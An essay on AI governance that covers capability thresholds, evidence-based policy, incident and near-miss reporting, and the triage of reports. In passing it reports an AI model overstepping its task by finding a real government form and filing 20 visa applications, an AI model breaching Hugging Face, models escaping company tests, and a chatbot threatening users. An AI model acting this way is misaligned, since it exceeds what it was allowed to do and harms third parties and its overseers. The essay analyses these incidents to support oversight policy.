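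Outside reviewers can make it harder for a company to reinterpret a threshold in private. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's AI research threshold.

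Five days later, Anthropic announced in a financial filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. The day before the filing, the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was not certain of this. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes.

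The announcement is strong evidence that Anthropic will not always move a threshold to avoid reaching it. It is also a clear example of a company applying a rule to a danger it expects but has not yet seen. But Anthropic had already reduced the consequences of reaching a threshold. The 2023 policy required it to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for the next level. Under version 3.4, a model that crosses the AI research threshold requires an outside review if Anthropic removes important material from the public risk report. Anthropic has to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it is clearly ahead of its competitors or when all of them have strong safeguards and it doesn't.

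## Ways to keep threat models ahead of incidents

When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had reached its AI research threshold, it relied partly on what it expected of models it had not yet built. Many people think governments need firmer evidence than that before they regulate, while others reply that governments won't get that firmer evidence unless they regulate first.

### How much evidence should a rule need?

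The second argument, made by Stephen Casper and two other researchers in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, is that a government acting only on existing evidence will tend to neglect problems that companies keep private or researchers can't easily study. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their products and choose what to publish. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also harder to measure. Researchers can easily check whether a chatbot makes openly hostile statements about an ethnic group, but subtler prejudice is harder to detect.

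Casper and colleagues divide regulation into substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to pass a process rule, which will produce more evidence. They list 15 goals for process rules, including model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully met nine of these goals and the United States one.

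Others worry that early rules will address the wrong risks and then stay in force. The investor Martin Casado argues that governments should not create new rules for AI until they know what risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers, explains that someone has to predict a harm to write a rule that prevents it, and that AI has so many uses that the rule may cover far too much.

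Casper and colleagues distrust some appeals to evidence. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Five of Bommasani's group also had industry ties that their article did not disclose. But an interest in the outcome doesn't make an argument wrong, and the two groups disagree less than it seems, since Bommasani's group objected only to highly committal policies and itself called for incident reporting. One of the five, Fei-Fei Li, later helped lead the expert group whose advice shaped SB 53.

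Casper's argument depends on process rules revealing evidence that would otherwise stay hidden. California's reporting rule for driverless cars suggests that they can. The state requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the driverless-car cases in the AI Incident Database, which come from the news. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.123, so someone relying on the news would have learned almost nothing about when collisions rose or fell.

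A badly drafted process rule may produce much less. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The public learned of the breach because the companies disclosed it. Data breach laws have had similar gaps. Some states exempted encrypted data from their reporting rules, so companies did not report thefts in which the attacker also took the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1 percent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches, according to research cited in Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

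AI rules have rarely been hard to undo so far, although the opposing argument depends on the assumption that early rules are. Trump revoked Biden's order within 15 months. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, then postponed it until at least June 2026. Federal courts blocked laws on election deepfakes in California and Hawaii because the laws were so broad that they might have suppressed parody and satire. Legislators do write overbroad rules, then, but courts can correct them. A law becomes harder to remove once agencies and companies have organized around it. The 1962 drug law, for example, has outlasted six decades of criticism.

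Delay can also be hard to undo. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) compare AI with a pandemic. Closing a border does the most good before a disease has spread, when governments know least about it. If an AI failure could spread through connected systems in the same way, the case for a strong response might weaken as the evidence improved, because there would be less harm left to prevent. This is the form of the Collingridge dilemma in which waiting does the most harm.

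The case for early process rules therefore seems strong, while the case for early bans depends on how fast and reversible the harm would be. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policies. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose their reasons, and officials check the companies' claims. California still has to decide how detailed company frameworks must be and how officials will sort incident reports.

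### Learning from near misses

Near misses can reveal a danger before it causes harm, and they are much more common than serious harm. Wei and Heim, who examined incident reporting in nine American industries, cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If that ratio held for AI agents, investigators could have up to 300 near misses to learn from by the time of the first harmful event.

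The best-known system for reporting near misses is in aviation. Since 1975, American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers have been able to report their own mistakes and other hazards to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. NASA has received more than two million reports, some of which revealed hazards that no other source had. This is good evidence that people will report near misses if they feel safe doing so. It doesn't show how many crashes the reports prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons during the same period.

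Rail regulators copied the system, also with NASA's help, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined. Some later left because they thought it wasn't working. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be as cooperative as airlines. AI companies compete fiercely, share little about their models, and have almost no labor unions, which help run some of the other aviation programs. Near misses involving AI can also happen in any industry, so no single group of workers would see most of them.

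In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a near miss of its own. It had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them. The White House then told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling them. This shows that even a minor near miss that harms nobody can draw an official response if the government knows about it.

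But Anthropic chose to report the visa applications. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies still decide how, when and what to report. The Hugging Face breach was reportable under the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI notified the European authorities. However, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) warns that future incidents may not be reportable. GovAI recommends requiring reports of near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. It also proposes trying out safe harbors, which would protect companies that report early and honestly.

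Safe harbors let a company avoid a penalty by reporting its own incidents, which may leave victims feeling that it has escaped justice. But companies will report less if every report can lead to a fine. Wei and Heim found few systems intended both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, and they suggest running a separate system for each purpose.

Standard reporting forms may also leave out the most important information. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that security reports usually assume a criminal attacked a system and harmed its operator. At Hugging Face, the attacker was an AI model whose developer had not chosen the target. A form with no space for the model's instructions, tools and reasoning would have left out most of what OpenAI needed to learn. Someone must also act on each report, and *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends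 fixed routines for turning near misses into new tests, product changes and policies.

### Tracking a harm from its first case

Public health agencies often have to act before they know how many people are sick. They estimate what stage an outbreak has reached and choose measures to match. Abraham and colleagues propose doing the same for each type of AI incident, using six phases:

- No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded a case, though some may have happened.
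- Rare occurrence: a few scattered cases appear.
- Rapid expansion, unmitigated: cases grow faster than use of the technology.
- Endemic, unmitigated: cases level off at a high rate, and nothing has reduced them much.
- Endemic, mitigated: cases continue, but they are fewer and less severe.
- Rare, mitigated: safeguards keep cases uncommon and mild.

The first phase helps analysts anticipate harm because it keeps risks on the list before they have hurt anyone. To decide which phase a harm is in, analysts correct the raw incident count for late reports, media attention and the amount of use. For example, if driverless cars have twice as many crashes in a year when they drive twice as far, their crash rate per mile hasn't changed.

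To test the method, Abraham and colleagues used software to assign a phase to each month of driverless-car incidents, once from news reports and once from California's mandatory collision reports. The two versions agreed in 15.3 percent of months, compared with the 9.7 percent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, the share of possible agreement beyond chance that two methods achieve, is (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097), or about 0.06, which means almost no agreement beyond chance.

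They conclude that experts should assign the phases, using the software's results as one source of information. To demonstrate this, they read the news reports themselves and identified three turning points, including the withdrawal of the company Cruise after an accident in October 2023. But they had already analyzed the collision data, so this wasn't a fair test of what experts could work out without it.

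For deepfakes, the software dated a lasting rise in risk to March 2022, about a year before the raw number of incidents surged. But it used data up to September 2025, so nobody could have received that warning in March 2022. Abraham and colleagues also link the rise to two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, which didn't come out until 2023. The phases may help officials describe a harm that has already appeared, but this study doesn't show that they give early warning.

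### Looking for risks that nobody has listed

In horizon scanning, analysts regularly search research papers, test results and expert opinion for early signs of new risks. In 2022, for example, they could have found the experiment that used drug-design software to identify possible chemical weapons. An agency would then try to describe who might misuse such software, what else they would need, and which step a rule could block.

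There is little direct evidence that horizon scanning leads to earlier AI rules. Past warnings suggest that spotting a risk is often easier than getting anyone to act on it. Researchers described fake nudes and addictive chatbots long before legislators did much about either. A scan would be more useful if an agency had to publish, by a deadline, what it planned to do about each finding.

Governments can also require companies to look for new risks themselves. The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names. The July 2026 version of California's SB 1119 required companies to assess several broad kinds of foreseeable harm to children. To search seriously, a company might invite outside experts to attack a model, read records of what the model did in tests, and ask it to find ways around its own restrictions.

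Anthropic found break-ins when it reviewed its past tests, but it already knew what to look for from OpenAI's disclosure. The review is therefore weak evidence that a company can find a danger nobody has described.

A company could also meet a vague duty to search for risks by listing a few safe answers. One remedy, among the 15 goals of Casper and colleagues, is to let courts compare a company's safety documents with its competitors'. If four developers had listed a risk and a fifth had not, the fifth would have to explain why. The comparison would not help if all five had missed the risk.

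### Rules that can change

A capability threshold lets legislators write a rule for models that don't exist yet. OpenAI's pause over Astra suggests such thresholds can work within a company, although companies can also change their own thresholds.

Legislators can't move a threshold as easily, so some laws let an agency do it. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 calculations through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. It can add to the list of high-risk uses the same way. Kolt and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify what the Commission would need to learn before changing that list. They don't consider this a flaw, because no one can foresee every situation. But if the law doesn't say what should prompt a change, officials may wait for a scandal before making one.

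A fixed review date can prompt officials to act in a year without a major incident. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to review its lists of high-risk and banned uses every year. By January 2027 and every year after that, California's technology department must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions of the models and developers it covers. Only the legislature can adopt these changes, so a review may not change the law. The EU's new ban on tools for making fake nudes came from lawmakers reacting to the Grok scandal, not from an annual review.

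Singapore relies on guidance, which it revises every 6 to 12 months. It published a framework for AI agents in January 2026, about six months before the Hugging Face breach. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology likewise calls its AI risk framework a "living document". Officials can revise guidance quickly because they don't need a vote, but companies can ignore it without penalty. Singapore's record shows that a government can keep its advice up to date, but it isn't evidence that companies follow that advice.

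Flexible rules are also easier to weaken, as Trump showed when he revoked Biden's order. Frequent changes cost money too, since a company may redesign its testing for one version and have to redo it six months later.

### How far ahead a threshold must look

A threshold has to allow for progress made while legislators write the law. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

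Suppose legislators want a law to cover only models more capable than any that exist when it takes effect. The law needs 32 months, close to the lower estimate of the EU's median delay. The distance they must look ahead is the yearly rate of progress multiplied by the time in years:

14 × 32/12 ≈ 37 points

If progress is twice as fast, the distance also doubles:

28 × 32/12 ≈ 75 points

The faster rate is worth considering because Anthropic's November announcement concerned a threshold that depends on AI progress doubling in speed. If legislators plan for progress of 14 points a year and it is 28, models will pass the threshold after 16 months, and the law will arrive 16 months after the first models it was meant to cover.

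| Time needed to make or change the rule | Distance at 14 points a year | Distance at 28 points a year | Error if progress doubles unexpectedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 months | 37 points | 75 points | 37 points |
| 12 months | 14 points | 28 points | 14 points |
| 6 months | 7 points | 14 points | 7 points |

The last column is the best argument for letting agencies amend a threshold. An agency that can change the threshold in six months may forecast as badly as the legislature, but its error will be less than a fifth as large.

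Rule-makers have to look even further ahead when they set thresholds based on computing power. Kolt and colleagues report that the computing power used to train AI models grew an average of four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, it grows 40- to 73-fold in 32 months. Biden's threshold was about five times the estimated computing power used to train GPT-4, which amounts to only about a year of growth.

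None of these scales measures danger directly. A model could gain 37 points mostly by getting better at mathematics, while a smaller gain in hacking might matter more. A law on cyberattacks would work better with a threshold based on hacking tests, if those tests stayed hard enough to be useful.

Legislators would also need good forecasts, and recent ones have been poor. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached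 94 percent by September.

Some forecasts proved wrong almost immediately. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected FrontierMath's problems to "resist AIs for several years at least". Kolt and colleagues recount that OpenAI's o3 model then solved more than a quarter of them, while earlier models had solved 2 percent.

If a law is meant to cover only future models, this record suggests setting its thresholds higher than the average forecast implies. But Todd's scores mainly concern AI capabilities and revenue. They don't show that people also underestimate how much harm AI will do, which depends on safeguards and on how people choose to use the models. Company leaders made the best forecasts of progress, but their predictions of harm deserve more suspicion because they have a financial interest in how governments respond.

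### The cost of false alarms

A government that looks for risks early will worry about some that never cause harm. The epidemics that biologists feared before Asilomar, for instance, never came.

Suppose analysts examine 100 suspected risks, of which five are real. They flag four of the five real risks and 19 of the other 95, so 19 of their 23 alarms are false. Each real risk would do $1 billion of damage, and a strict rule costing $100 million would prevent half of that.

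If the government adopts a strict rule after every alarm, it spends $2.3 billion to prevent $2 billion of damage. Suppose it instead responds to each alarm with a $5 million reporting rule, for a total of $115 million. If the reports show which four risks are real, it can then adopt strict rules for those four for $400 million. This prevents the same $2 billion of damage for $515 million.

The example assumes that the reports identify the real risks before anyone suffers harm. If the harm comes too quickly or is irreversible, the government may have to accept some false alarms. LawAI considers preventive rules more valuable in these cases. It also points out that the two approaches burden different people first. A preventive rule costs developers money, and they usually pass the cost on to customers. If the government waits, victims suffer the harm first and may never get compensation.

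Officials who raise 19 false alarms may also find that nobody listens to their next warning, even if it is real. This is another reason to start with modest rules, since a mistaken request for information is less embarrassing than a mistaken ban. Stanford HAI argues that incident reports can help governments regulate only where gaps exist, and that a reporting system can start small without a large new agency.

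### Which reports get read

A reporting system may produce more reports than officials can read. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated an office that can handle about half of its workload. Each month it receives an average of 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organized public testing and 5 from experts.

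Each simulated report has a cost to investigate, a potential damage *d*, and an accessibility *a* between 0 and 1, which measures how easily people could encounter or exploit the problem. Its priority score is ln(1 + *a* × *d*). A user's report with an accessibility of 0.7 and a damage of 100 scores ln(71), or about 4.3. An expert's report with an accessibility of 0.3 and a damage of 1,000 scores ln(301), or about 5.7. The logarithm keeps a few extreme reports from dominating.

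The study ran each of four policies 100 times over 15 simulated months, using the first three months to estimate the workload. One policy took reports in order of arrival, and another chose them at random. A third took the reports with the highest scores first. The fourth also used scores but selected reports to cover different types of risk.

| Policy | Average potential damage per report handled | Average priority score | Average cost per report |
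|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 181 | 3.25 | 8.60 |
| Random | 205 | 3.22 | 8.17 |
| Highest priority first | 559 | 4.81 | 11.18 |
| Priority with variety | 458 | 4.54 | 9.67 |

When the office handled high-scoring reports first, the average damage of the reports it handled tripled, which is unsurprising because damage is part of the score. The policy also gave more weight to reports from experts because the researchers had assumed that experts find more damaging problems.

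Cebrian and colleagues then let the office's choice of which reports to handle affect who reports later. People report more if the office handles a larger share of their reports than they expect, and less if it handles a smaller share. Handling reports about a risk also makes that risk less common, while neglected risks can return. Over time, experts reported more and the public reported less. Security and alignment problems declined, but problems with harmful content and ordinary users' experience came back.

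In the model, a group's motivation to report starts at 1 and each month becomes

*I* × (1 + *γ*(*π* − *β*)),

where *π* is the share of its reports that the office handles, *β* is the share it expects, and *γ* sets how quickly people react. Motivation can't fall below 0.5 or rise above 1.5. Suppose *γ* is 0.2 and everyone expects the office to handle half of their reports, but it handles 90 percent of those from experts and 20 percent of those from users. Experts' motivation grows by 8 percent a month and reaches its maximum in six months. Users' motivation shrinks by 6 percent a month and reaches its minimum in twelve. If reports rise and fall in proportion, experts now send 7.5 a month instead of 5, and users send 12.5 instead of 25. An official looking only at the totals might think that users' problems had halved, when users had simply stopped reporting them.

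The researchers chose most of these numbers by judgment. They also applied their scoring method to 152,296 real ChatGPT conversations with toxic content, and prioritizing high scores again brought the most damaging cases forward. But they calculated damage from how toxic the language was, so this doesn't test how real officials or the people who report to them behave.

None of the four policies favors whatever was last in the news, but the same feedback could worsen a policy that did. If officials respond to every report of a model escaping from a test but to few other reports, people will learn to look for escapes and report them. The next year's figures will then make escapes look like the main problem, and a reporting system meant to reveal new risks could direct attention to old ones instead.

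Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, already see such a gap. After the Hugging Face breach, policy experts worried about models escaping from the leading companies' tests. Matias and Zhang are more concerned that freely available AI models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads, as University of Toronto researchers demonstrated in June 2026. People can run these models on their own machines, so a rule requiring reports only from the largest developers would probably miss such an attack.

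Officials could reduce the problem by choosing some reports at random. If the simulated office chose one report in ten at random and the rest by priority, the average damage per report would be about 0.9 × 559 + 0.1 × 205 = 524, only 6 percent less than if it chose them all by priority. But officials would regularly see reports they would otherwise skip.
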